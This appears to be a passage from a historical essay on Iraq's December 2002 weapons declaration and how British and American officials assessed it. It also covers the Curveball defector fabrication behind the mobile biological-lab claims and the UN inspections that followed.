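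### Blix and ElBaradei ask for evidence

On 19 December Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's central claim. Some governments said they had convincing evidence that the claim was false, but UNMOVIC had none. Because Iraq had supplied little new information or documentation, the questions that UNSCOM and the Amorim panel had listed in 1999 were all still open.

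Most of them lacked supporting evidence. Blix mentioned only one contradiction of Iraq's account that day, on anthrax, where there were signs that Iraq had misstated how much it produced and destroyed between 1988 and 1991. By 9 January he could also point to figures that did not match those in Iraq's earlier declarations, and to documents found by UNSCOM that conflicted with Iraq's account of VX.

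ElBaradei took a similar view. In a press briefing transcribed by the IAEA (2002), he said Iraq was cooperating well "in terms of process", by opening sites promptly, but needed to do much more to supply evidence. He gave the example of aluminium tubes. Iraqi officials had admitted in Baghdad that they tried to buy them, but the declaration gave no details of the attempt. ElBaradei and Blix said they would accept documents, testimony from people who took part in the destruction, or physical samples.

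Blix explained in January why he would not presume Iraq innocent. He said a court may acquit a person accused of possessing illegal weapons if there is no evidence, but a state that had used such weapons and wanted others to believe it had none left would have to show solid evidence or hand over what remained. Otherwise the inspectors could only report that they had no assurance the weapons were gone.

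This was a reasonable rule for deciding when to close a file, though a disarmed Iraq might be unable to satisfy it. Blix did not claim that an open file meant a hidden weapon. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's science adviser, dismissed the criticism, saying that people who claimed the declaration had gaps "have not read it", as Global Policy Forum records. He did not answer the specific questions Blix had raised.

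### Untrue, incomplete and unverifiable

In his briefings, Blix distinguished several faults that governments tended to treat as one. A declaration is untrue if it contains a false statement. It is incomplete if it leaves out something its author had a duty to include. It is unverifiable if readers have no means of checking it, even if every word of it is true.

The central claim of Iraq's declaration could not be verified in December 2002. The biological part was incomplete because the growth media table was missing, and the missile part probably contained at least one untrue statement. According to the JIC, Iraq stated that it had tested one of its new missiles 23 times since 2001, always to less than the permitted 150 kilometres. But Blix found in Iraq's latest half-yearly monitoring report that the Al Samoud had exceeded the limit in 13 flights, once reaching 183 kilometres. If the two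 passages refer to the same missile, Iraq made a false statement in the declaration and gave the correct figures in the monitoring report.

The differences matter because each fault calls for a different response. Iraq could correct an untrue figure or add a missing table within days, but it could not produce a record that nobody had made or that it had burned in 1991. An untrue statement about missile tests is also weak evidence of whether a country has anthrax.

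The Council's wording covered some of these faults better than others. In paragraphs 3 and 4 of resolution 1441, the Council demanded a complete declaration without false statements or omissions, but did not expressly ask for proof. Blix interpreted the resolution as a chance for Iraq to submit evidence that would make its account verifiable. This was sensible, since the inspectors could make little use of an account that nobody could check. But a true statement without proof is not a false statement or, in the ordinary sense, an omission.

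### The British assessment

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had made up his mind before the JIC discussed and approved its assessment on 18 December. On 16 December he told President Bush by telephone that the declaration "was patently false" and that they now needed proof of this, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* (2016).

Analysts at the Defence Intelligence Staff had compared the declaration with Iraq's previous declarations, British intelligence records, and the dossier on Iraqi weapons that the British government had published in September. Their paper, dated 16 December and attached to the JIC's assessment, contains the harshest verdict, that the declaration was "neither current, accurate, nor complete". The committee's own main findings were more limited. It judged that Iraq had not dealt with the questions left over from 1999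 and had mostly repeated old information, and that nothing new in the text changed British assessments.

The comparison with Iraq's earlier declarations was sound. It showed how much of the text Iraq had reused. It also showed that Iraq now denied ever having meant its early unmanned aircraft, including a converted MiG-21 fighter, to spray biological agents, although it had told UNSCOM otherwise. The analysts did find the history of the nuclear programme before 1991 largely accurate and said that intelligence corroborated it. The JIC called the nuclear part "accurate as far as it goes, although not complete".

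The comparison with the September dossier was much less useful. The British government had stated in the dossier that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons, had recently produced more agent, was still working on a nuclear weapon and had kept up to 20 missiles with a range of 650 kilometres. The JIC now faulted Iraq for making "no attempt" to deal with these points. A country with no such weapons or programmes could only deny having them, which Iraq had done in general terms in the declaration and in detail in an earlier rebuttal of the dossier. The JIC mentioned the rebuttal in its conclusion but did not change its judgment. The Iraq Inquiry later criticised the committee for turning the dossier into a test for Iraq, because setting the standard was up to the UN, not Britain.

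The analysts were also working from incomplete papers. They had read the English text and translated what seemed to be the key Arabic sections, but could not guarantee that they had found everything of interest. A full UN translation was not due until 24 December. Britain also did not have the half-yearly reports for 1998 to 2002 that Iraq had given UNMOVIC in November. Iraq referred readers to these reports for its missile test results and for details of two new drones. Some apparent omissions may have been in papers that the analysts had not seen. The JIC acknowledged that the untranslated parts might fill some of the gaps, but thought this unlikely.

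### The eight American complaints

American officials began their review as soon as they had a copy of the declaration. The CIA led it at its headquarters, and teams at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department took part. One intelligence official told reporters that the United States did not have "a single 'gotcha'" on Iraq's purchasing abroad, but that it would take an extraordinary set of coincidences for Iraq not to be doing something illegal, The Vindicator reported.

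The government published its main objections on 19 December in the U.S. Department of State's *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002). This short fact sheet lists eight groups of omissions, most of them followed by a pointed question such as what Iraq was "trying to hide". It ends by ruling out accidents, editing oversights and technical mistakes. The complaints were of very different kinds:

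| Subject of the complaint | What kind of fault it was |
|---|---|
| Growth media that could have produced anthrax and other agents | Missing proof |
| VX production | Missing proof |
| 550 mustard shells, 400 bombs that could carry biological agents, and chemical ingredients | Missing proof |
| Nearly 30,000 empty munitions | Missing proof |
| Attempts to buy uranium from Niger | Intelligence later shown to be false |
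| Mobile biological weapons plants | Intelligence later shown to be false |
| Missiles with a range above 150 km, and fuel for them | A real breach over range, with an inference about a further missile |
| Unmanned aircraft for spraying biological agents | A real contradiction about the past, with an inference about the present |

Half of the complaints therefore repeated questions from 1999. The questions were fair, and Blix was asking most of them too. But after quoting UNSCOM's estimates of what Iraq could have grown, the State Department asked why Iraq had ignored "these dangerous agents in its tally". This wording treated the agents as certain to exist, when Iraq had never made them and so could not list them.

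The complaint about missiles was the best founded. The State Department said that Iraq's claim to have kept a larger missile within the 150-kilometre limit was not credible, and Iraq's own flight figures for the Al Samoud gave good reason to doubt it. The department also argued that Iraq was making fuels suited only to a type of missile it had not declared. This suspicion was reasonable, although the fuels were weaker evidence of such a missile than the missile itself would have been.

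The State Department correctly pointed out that Iraq had admitted in 1995 that a MiG-21 drone tested in 1991 was meant to carry a biological spray system. Iraq's denial in 2002 therefore misrepresented its past. The department then suggested that Iraq had acquired its current drones for the same purpose, but that did not follow from the old programme.

The list leaves out the illegal missile engines and the rebuilt chemical equipment, which were among the clearest violations in the whole declaration. American officials had had the full text for ten days, so the items were probably left out because Iraq had declared them and the list covered only omissions. But anyone who judged Iraq by the list alone would have missed some of the best evidence of its misconduct, as well as a sign that Iraq was sometimes willing to disclose such violations.

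### How the American analysis lost its doubts

The US Senate's intelligence committee investigated how the two complaints that rested on false intelligence got through the review, and reported in 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee found that a CIA analysis of the declaration did not include a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau had called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

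The CIA had completed that analysis on 17 December. Its only two points about the nuclear programme were that Iraq had not explained its purchases of aluminium tubes and had not acknowledged trying to buy uranium from Niger. Experts elsewhere in the government disputed both. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The paper mentioned neither objection, even though its title presented it as the analysis of the United States.

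Analysts from the State and Energy departments had gone to the CIA to read the declaration and had commented on it. They left before CIA staff wrote up the conclusions, and did not know that a paper was going to the White House. It reached the president without their review. When the State Department's analyst complained, a CIA analyst replied that every agency had been invited to take part. The complaint was passed on within the CIA on 23 December, but a second version of the paper, dated 30 December, still omitted the dissents. An Energy Department analyst warned in an e-mail that the United States had strong points to make about Iraq's defiance of the UN, but would look foolish if it relied on the claims about the tubes and Niger.

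The State Department's fact sheet was prepared just as hastily. An official drafted it on 18 December from a copy of the speech that John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, was to give the next day. The head of the CIA's weapons analysis centre approved the draft with a few changes and left in the reference to Niger. Separately, he advised the White House to replace "Niger" with "Africa" in the speech. On the afternoon of 19 December the State Department's own nuclear analyst asked for the word "reported" to be added before "efforts to procure uranium from Niger". The request came too late, and the fact sheet went onto the department's website unchanged. By the time officials cabled the text to American embassies, they had changed "Niger" to "abroad", but they never added "reported".

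The State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding a purchase that the department's own intelligence analysts did not believe in, and it left out the one cautious word that would have told readers the claim was in doubt. The claim spread further on 20 January 2003, when the president told Congress that Iraq had failed to declare "attempts to acquire uranium and the means to enrich it". Officials had drawn that passage from the CIA's analysis.

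### Faulting Iraq for not declaring what it did not have

Checking a declaration against intelligence is reasonable. A satellite photograph of an undeclared missile, for example, is evidence that the declaration is incomplete. But the check is only as reliable as the intelligence, and in December 2002 American and British officials often treated their intelligence as settled fact. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, spoke of "our knowledge" that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction.

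The reasoning from that starting point was circular. Officials believed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. Iraq did not declare any, so they concluded that the declaration was false. They then took the supposedly false declaration as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons, which strengthened their original belief, although no one had learned anything new about mobile plants. The JIC similarly assumed that the weapons existed when it reported intelligence that Iraq would "omit references to its banned weapons".

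American national security officials had also set a standard that a disarmed Iraq could hardly meet. On 8 December The New York Times reported their view that the declaration had to be more than accurate: it had to lead inspectors either to stores of weapons or to irrefutable evidence that Iraq had destroyed them. If Iraq had no weapons and no good records, even an honest declaration could do neither.

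A simple calculation shows how little a denial should have counted in either direction. Suppose that an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons. Suppose also that a government with hidden weapons would deny everything nine times out of ten, and otherwise admit to something, while a government without weapons would always deny having them. After a flat denial, the analyst's confidence should be:

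(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.89

The denial should have made the analyst very slightly less sure. These numbers are illustrative, but the direction of the change does not depend on them, as long as a government with nothing to hide is at least as likely to issue a denial as one with hidden weapons.

In a note of 30 January 2003, John Scarlett, the chairman of the JIC, explained Iraq's denial as a tactic. He argued that a partial admission would have been risky for Saddam because it might have led inspectors to whatever Iraq was still concealing, so it was better "to submit a flat denial leaving no loose ends". This was a plausible account of how a guilty government might behave, but in this part of his note Scarlett did not consider that an innocent government would have submitted the same denial.

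The circularity did not affect every criticism. Blix's objections about the growth media table, the names and the VX documents did not depend on assuming that Iraq was armed, because they rested on papers that Iraq had written or that inspectors had found there. After his December briefing, Blix also asked the United States and Britain to give the inspectors any evidence they had. Inspections based on that evidence could test the assumption that Iraq was armed.

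### Whether a bad declaration was a breach in itself

A stronger case against Iraq was that it had failed to comply with the Security Council, whether or not it still had any weapons. The Council had given Iraq a final opportunity and told it exactly what to provide. Iraq responded largely with old text, including a biological account that experts had already rejected. It left out information that it had, and it made at least one false statement about its past. Powell told reporters on 19 December that the omissions put Iraq in further material breach. An American statement of January 2003, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, called the declaration the first test under resolution 1441 and said Iraq had failed it.

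The legal basis for this view was paragraph 4, where "and" joined a bad declaration to a failure to comply and cooperate. The obvious reply was that both were required, so a bad declaration would not be enough while Iraq was letting inspectors in, as it was in December 2002. This reading also made practical sense, because it gave Iraq a chance to make up for a poor declaration by helping the inspectors.

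*Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion that John Yoo of the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the vice president's lawyer, is dated 7 December, the day Iraq handed over its declaration. Yoo had not seen the declaration and did not discuss its contents. He argued that "and" can mean "or" where the context requires it, and cited American court decisions that had read the word that way.

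Yoo mainly argued that requiring both elements for a further breach would lead to absurd results. Under that reading, Iraq could honestly declare a large arsenal, then refuse to disarm and attack the inspectors, and still not be in further breach. Or it could cooperate with every inspection and declare nothing. He also relied on a press release in which the United Nations summarised the resolution as meaning that "any false statement or omission" would be a further material breach.

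The absurd results are a good reason to doubt that the Council meant to require both elements. The press release is weaker evidence, because it was a summary for journalists and the Council had voted on the resolution itself. There is also a simpler argument for Yoo's conclusion. The resolution required a full declaration, so a seriously deficient one was already a failure to comply. On that reading, both elements would be present, and Yoo's conclusion would hold even if "and" meant that both were required.

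The harder question was how serious a fault had to be to count as a material breach. By Yoo's reading even a small omission might, but British lawyers and ministers disagreed. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, had told Parliament on 25 November that a material breach meant "something significant", such as serious obstruction or a pattern of smaller acts showing that Iraq did not intend to comply. On 6 December the Foreign Office advised that a breach had to involve a provision essential to the purpose of the 1991 ceasefire. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it held that defects in the declaration could not by themselves be a reason for war, but might amount to a material breach if inspectors later found significant discrepancies.

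Even this more careful British position allowed missing proof to be treated as evidence of guilt. The Foreign Office thought that if Iraq failed to demonstrate "convincingly" that it had destroyed the material UNSCOM had identified, this might show that it was concealing weapons. It added that much would depend on whether Iraq was being deliberately uncooperative or merely inefficient or confused. The caveat mattered because a country that had lost its records might look much like one that was withholding them.

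Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, thought paragraph 4 was getting too much attention. He put more weight on the opening paragraphs, which found Iraq already in breach and offered it a last chance. An unsigned British paper, which the Inquiry believes came from Greenstock's mission, compared Iraq to a convict on a suspended sentence. On this view, the question was whether Iraq had used up its last chance, and the faults in the declaration were only part of the answer.

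Governments also disagreed about who should decide. Yoo's office held that the president could determine for the United States that Iraq was in material breach, but under paragraph 4 any breach was to be reported to the Council "for assessment". A finding of breach would also not settle whether war was lawful. On 9 December Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, set out two views for the attorney general. The first was that only a further Council decision could authorise force. The second was that the Council had already authorised it, provided that Iraq missed its final opportunity and the Council then discussed the matter.

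Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, privately told American officials in mid-December that Blair would need clear evidence beyond an audit of the declaration before committing Britain to war. A persuasive defector or a revealing inspection would be best, but Dearlove put the chance of obtaining a defector or a "smoking gun" at about 20 per cent. Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, wrote on the report of these talks that "we should go flat out" to find one, and Blair wrote back, "absolutely".

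## Curveball and the mobile laboratories that did not exist

Beginning in early 2000, American intelligence agencies received reports from an Iraqi defector in Germany, an engineer codenamed Curveball, who described secret biological weapons plants mounted on trucks. He had invented the story, but it became the main basis for the American claim that Iraq was making biological weapons.

*Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by the Silberman-Robb commission, gives the fullest account of the case. President Bush appointed the commission to find out why the intelligence on Iraq had been wrong. It did not interview Curveball or the Germans who handled him. Their side comes mainly from the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, for which reporters spoke to about 30 current and former officials and other experts.

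### An asylum seeker's story

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer in his late twenties, flew to Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and would go to prison if they sent him home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story and told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team that equipped trucks to grow biological agents.

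BND officers questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. He said he had joined Hussein Kamil's military industry organisation in 1994 and the next year had gone to work for Rihab Taha, a microbiologist who had helped run the old biological programme. Taha's team planned mobile plants at six sites, he said, and used a scheme for raising crop yields as cover. He had visited only one of the six, Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses about ten miles south-east of Baghdad, where he claimed to have helped assemble a truck-mounted unit in 1997. He helped the Germans build a scale model of the site, which showed trucks entering and leaving a building at either end.

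He was vague about what the trucks did. According to the BND officials, he could not name the microbes, had only tested equipment, and never claimed to have seen anyone produce an agent. They also say he had only heard rumours of a 1998 accident at the site that killed 12 technicians. The commission, working from American records, says he claimed to have been there when it happened. The transcripts of his interviews might settle the point, but the BND would not give them to the CIA.

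### Why nobody checked the source

Curveball spoke Arabic and some English, BND officers wrote summaries in German, and a team from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated these into English. The DIA's human intelligence service then sent them to the CIA's weapons analysis centre. The commission counted almost 100 reports, while the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*, which draws on the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 investigation, gives the number as 112.

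Robin Butler, who led a British inquiry into the prewar intelligence, said that incomplete German reports had misled British analysts into thinking the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores. Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball. They said that he hated Americans and spoke no English. Intelligence services also habitually guard their sources, and the BND and the CIA had been on poor terms since the Cold War. Deseret News reported in 2004 that the BND still shared its file and sometimes put American questions to him. When a CIA officer later visited his parents in Baghdad, his mother said that he loved Americans and showed the officer a bedroom full of posters of American rock stars.

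Even without access to Curveball, the Americans could have tried to find out who he was. The DIA's human intelligence service did not try, because it saw its role as passing on reports and thought that judging a source was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge from the reports only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, not whether he had ever held the job he described. The commission called the service's failure even to attempt a check "a major failure in operational tradecraft".

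The analysts had some reason to find the story plausible. A UN inspector had speculated in 1992 that Iraq might be using mobile plants, and UNSCOM had found handwritten Iraqi notes that mentioned mobile fermentation. In 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, inspectors also stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream", but found that they contained ice cream. The story's agreement with inspectors' existing suspicions was weaker support than it seemed, because an engineer living in Baghdad could have heard of those suspicions.

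### The first warnings

The CIA's first doubts date from May 2000, when the Germans let one American meet Curveball. He was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA (the Los Angeles Times describes him as a doctor), and the BND introduced him to Curveball as a German. He tested Curveball's blood for signs of exposure to a biological agent, or of vaccination against one, which would have supported his story of the accident. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball had a severe hangover and spoke excellent English, contrary to what the Germans had said. German officials deny that Curveball had a drinking problem.

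In early 2001 the CIA learned that the BND had lost track of its source and considered him "out of control". This suggested that he was unstable, though not necessarily dishonest. A more serious problem emerged that year, when two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks were supposed to take.

American analysts disregarded the wall because they could not reconcile it with the rest of Curveball's account. They suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. When images of another site showed no mobile plant where a different informant had placed one, they similarly reasoned that Iraq must be hiding it.

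In April 2002 another intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's, told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said. But it added that it was not convinced he was wholly reliable, and that some of his behavior was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators. CIA analysts considered the message but still trusted him, because his reports were detailed and technically sound and other sources seemed to confirm them.

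### What the other sources added

A month later the DIA issued a formal warning about one of those other sources. He was a former major in Iraqi intelligence, and the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam, had brought him to the DIA in February 2002. He supplied a single report, that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. He said the laboratories were for research, not production, but he did not know what the research was. He passed a lie detector test, but the officer who questioned him thought somebody had coached him.

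In a May 2002 notice, the DIA called his information unreliable and in places "pure fabrication". But it did not withdraw the original report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it applied to. By July they were using the report again.

Two more informants each provided one report on mobile plants. An asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable production facilities at an armaments factory. He took this back in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled the report. The other man described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and the commission published little else about him. The Los Angeles Times calls all three men frauds, while the commission says more cautiously that they "proved problematic".

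Even before these sources were discredited, they had added little to Curveball's account. Each had contributed one report, against roughly a hundred from Curveball, and none could confirm that he had worked at Djerf al Nadaf. The analysts also relied on satellite photographs of the buildings he had named. The photographs showed that the buildings existed, but he could have known that without ever having seen a weapon. According to a CIA memorandum of December 2002, American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. Leitenberg has questioned this claim in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*. Even if the claim was true, it showed only that somebody could build such a plant.

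Some invented figures show how differently the buildings and the wall should have counted. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that Curveball is genuine. A genuine witness would place the buildings correctly 95 times in 100, and a liar who knew the area 90 times. A genuine witness would describe a truck route through a solid wall 5 times in 100, and a liar 50 times. The odds then become:

1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) × (0.05 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.11

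The chance that Curveball is genuine is then about 10 per cent. Confirming the buildings hardly changes the odds, while the wall cuts them by a factor of ten. The analysts had counted the buildings as support and explained the wall away.

The two governments also reassured each other. BND officials say the Americans told them many times that three or four sources supported Curveball. CIA staff cited a 2001 meeting at which all the services involved had judged his core reporting reliable.

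### From "could" to "has"

American assessments of Iraq's biological weapons became much firmer after Curveball appeared, as the wording that the commission and the Los Angeles Times quote makes clear:

| Date | American judgment |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
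| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units (George Tenet, director of the CIA) |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons, a judgment made with "high confidence" |

The last entry comes from the National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, which Congress received days before voting to authorise war. Gaps in Iraq's accounting contributed to the change, but the commission found that the reports of mobile plants were decisive. Those reports came mainly from Curveball.

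The BND had finished its main interviews with Curveball by September 2001. It spoke to him again in May 2002, according to Musings on Iraq (2011), a blog on the country's recent history, and he later said he had lied then too. The Los Angeles Times found that the CIA based its stronger warnings on its analysts' calculation of the most that seven mobile plants could produce running nonstop, and that it had no new intelligence from him. Curveball had claimed firsthand knowledge of only one of the seven.

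The estimate attributed its claims about the plants to "multiple" sources and described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". That word apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a reader in Congress or the White House would naturally have taken it to mean that someone had vetted him. The estimate did not mention that American intelligence officers had never questioned him or that the Germans found him hard to manage.

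Two months later, officials faulted Iraq's declaration for not mentioning the plants, which did not exist. The White House complained that Iraq had given no information about "its mobile biological weapon agent facilities", and the State Department made much the same complaint in its fact sheet of 19 December. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, noted in an editorial that Iraq had mentioned only mobile refrigeration vehicles and food-testing laboratories.

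### The argument inside the CIA

By then CIA officers were arguing about whether to believe Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's operations in Europe, had lunch with a BND officer in Washington in early autumn 2002 and asked for access to him. Drumheller says the officer replied that Curveball was "crazy" and probably a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

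On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the matter. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted Curveball. She said his reports had improved over time and he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. The CIA's chief analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The analyst said she had confirmed many of the details on the internet, and Henoch answered that Curveball had probably found them there too.

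McLaughlin's assistant thought the analyst knew the case best, and her view prevailed. In a memorandum the next day, he set out at length the reasons for believing Curveball, but mentioned that the Americans had no access to him and that the Germans might be "downgrading" their opinion.

Also on 20 December, the BND refused another request to see Curveball but agreed that the Americans could use his information publicly if they protected him. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's Berlin station warned that no one had been able to verify the information, that the source was "problematical", and that headquarters should think very seriously before using it on such an important subject.

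On 4 February the specialist who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech that Colin Powell was to give at the UN the next day, and wrote to the deputy head of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons to object. The deputy head replied, in a now notorious e-mail, that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The e-mail added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if the doubts were sincere, but there is no evidence that anyone gave that warning. The deputy head later said that the remark about the war was only a personal opinion that it looked inevitable.

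### Powell's speech

Powell spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful material from the speech, and said he pressed especially hard on the mobile plants. Tenet and his deputies told him the evidence was solid. On 5 February Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons factories "on wheels and on rails" that could make enough agent in one month to kill many thousands of people. He described his main witness as an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of the plants and was there during an accident that killed 12 technicians.

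Powell said other sources corroborated this account, and he used the report from the former major whom the DIA had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended the preparatory meetings on 2 and 3 February but did not realise that the material under discussion came from the same man.

Powell illustrated the trucks with drawings that CIA artists had made from Curveball's sketches, because no one had a photograph. The BND officer in charge of Curveball's case watched on television and was appalled to hear such weak information presented as fact. He had assumed the Americans had much more evidence from satellites and spies.

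Iraqi officials took the accusation seriously enough to search the country for the trailers. A former CIA official who helped question them after the war said they were terrified that the story was true, because they could not explain it.

### Who was warned

Drumheller says he told his superiors about the problem more than once, but they remember it differently. The commission does not name him or Henoch, but Prados (2007) identifies them both and compares the accounts in *The Record on Curveball*, a collection of declassified documents.

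| Event | One account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch, autumn 2002 | Drumheller: the BND officer called Curveball a probable fabricator | The BND officer, according to Tenet: he said only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify |
| Meeting with the head of CIA operations, James Pavitt, December 2002 | Henoch: Pavitt told her that judging Curveball was up to the analysts | Pavitt: he does not recall the meeting, but would have taken that view |
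| Meeting with McLaughlin, around late January 2003 | Drumheller: McLaughlin said, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin: he remembers no such meeting, and his calendar does not list one |
| Telephone call with Tenet, 4 February 2003 | Drumheller: he said that the German reporting had problems | Tenet: he asked for a telephone number, and they did not discuss Curveball |

Some evidence supports Drumheller's account. Henoch and Pavitt both remembered him describing the conversation with McLaughlin soon afterwards, though they knew of it only from him. McLaughlin acknowledged that he asked the chief analyst about Curveball in January or February and received strong assurances, so he knew that someone had raised a question. But McLaughlin said in 2005 that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known it came from a likely fabricator.

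The written warnings were milder than the spoken ones that Drumheller and Henoch describe. In an e-mail before the December meeting, Henoch wrote that Curveball had probably had some access to what he described and had been "embellishing, a bit". The Berlin cable described his information as unverified, not false. Drumheller told the commission that the lunch had seemed "no big deal" to him because he assumed that the agency had other evidence. The commission concluded that doubts reached McLaughlin in some form, perhaps without the details that made them alarming. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed any of them on to Powell.

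That omission is hard to defend on anyone's version of events. Even if the BND officer never used the word "fabricator", the agency knew that it had not questioned its most important source on biological weapons and that his own handlers could not confirm his story. If Powell had been told this, he could have decided what to do with the information.

BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had always described the information as unproven. Yet the BND had consented to its public use, officially stood by its source, and gave him housing and a monthly payment. A service can let an ally use a report without vouching for it, but the two were easy to confuse. Tenet writes that he never saw the BND president's letter of December 2002 and heard only that the Germans had cleared the material.

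### The trailers

In April and May 2003, after the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers fitted with what looked like laboratory equipment. Curveball examined photographs and said he had not worked on these two, but some components resembled those he had installed at Djerf al Nadaf. On 28 May the CIA and DIA published a paper presenting the trailers as part of a biological weapons programme. Iraqis had explained that the equipment made hydrogen, which the agencies dismissed as a "cover story". Bush then told a Polish television reporter, "We found the weapons of mass destruction."

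The State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days. The DIA ordered a secret review, in which only one of 15 analysts still thought the trailers were for biological weapons, and that analyst had helped write the original paper. Hamish Killip, a British specialist who inspected the trailers for the Iraq Survey Group, called the equipment "singularly inappropriate" for the purpose. The group eventually agreed with the Iraqi explanation, concluding that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers only to generate hydrogen, a gas used to fill weather balloons.

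### Withdrawal and confession

Investigators searching for the mobile plants also looked into Curveball's past. One of the CIA analysts who had championed him, known publicly only as Jerry, went to Baghdad in 2003 and helped find his personnel file. Curveball had claimed to be first in his engineering class, but he had come last. He had been a trainee engineer, not a project manager, and his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. The supposed designers of the trucks did not know who he was. Travel records later confirmed that he was abroad at the time of the 1998 accident he had described.

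By the end of October the analysts in Iraq had told the head of the Survey Group that the reporting was "all false". Their superiors at the CIA were slower to accept this. According to the agency's inspector general, senior managers wanted the search in Iraq to finish and hoped to question Curveball themselves before they corrected anything. The agency was also somewhat reluctant to admit the error. Jerry's office director accused him of "making waves", and the agency moved him out of the weapons centre. Killip resigned in March 2004 because he believed the CIA was covering up the truth about the trailers.

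That same month the BND finally let a CIA officer who spoke fluent German question Curveball. The officer showed him the satellite images and asked how trucks could have passed through a six-foot wall. Curveball suggested that someone had doctored the picture, and after more such questions he stopped answering. In May the CIA told its stations that he "appears to be fabricating", and the CIA and the DIA withdrew all his reports. Tracing the reports took more than a month. The agencies had no system that recorded which source supported each statement in the other papers and briefings that had drawn on his claims.

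Investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed Curveball. The CIA concluded that he had wanted asylum in Germany. The timing fits that conclusion, since he largely stopped cooperating after he received asylum in 2001. In 2005 a BND analyst said that Curveball still insisted his story was true.

Curveball admitted the lie in February 2011, in a Guardian interview republished by Common Dreams (2011), and gave a political motive. The Deccan Herald quotes him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime." According to DefenceTalk, he also said that he had backed away from his story when the BND confronted him with a denial from his former boss, and that the Germans had kept taking him seriously. He repeated the confession to the BBC the next year, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012).

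Curveball's story may have had a small basis in fact. Records that the Survey Group recovered from his old workplace show that in 1995 Iraqi officials considered mounting seed-handling machinery on trucks, but decided to install it in warehouses like those at Djerf al Nadaf.

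## What inspectors found between December 2002 and March 2003

While CIA officers in Washington argued about Curveball, UN inspectors were in Iraq and could check claims like his. They could also test the declaration by visiting sites Iraq had listed and sites it had not.

Inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspectors had visited before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. The two agencies found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had started making them again. They also found a missile that exceeded the range limit, some empty chemical warheads and several smaller violations.

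### Access to sites and people

The Security Council had strengthened the inspectors' powers in resolution 1441. According to the Arms Control Association's chronology, they could enter any site without delay, stop vehicles and aircraft from moving around it, and interview anyone in private, in Iraq or abroad. The special procedures for presidential sites that Annan had negotiated in 1998 no longer applied.

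Iraq opened its sites promptly. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, reported on 14 February that inspectors always arrived without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. By then the inspectors had collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples and screened three-quarters of them, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations.

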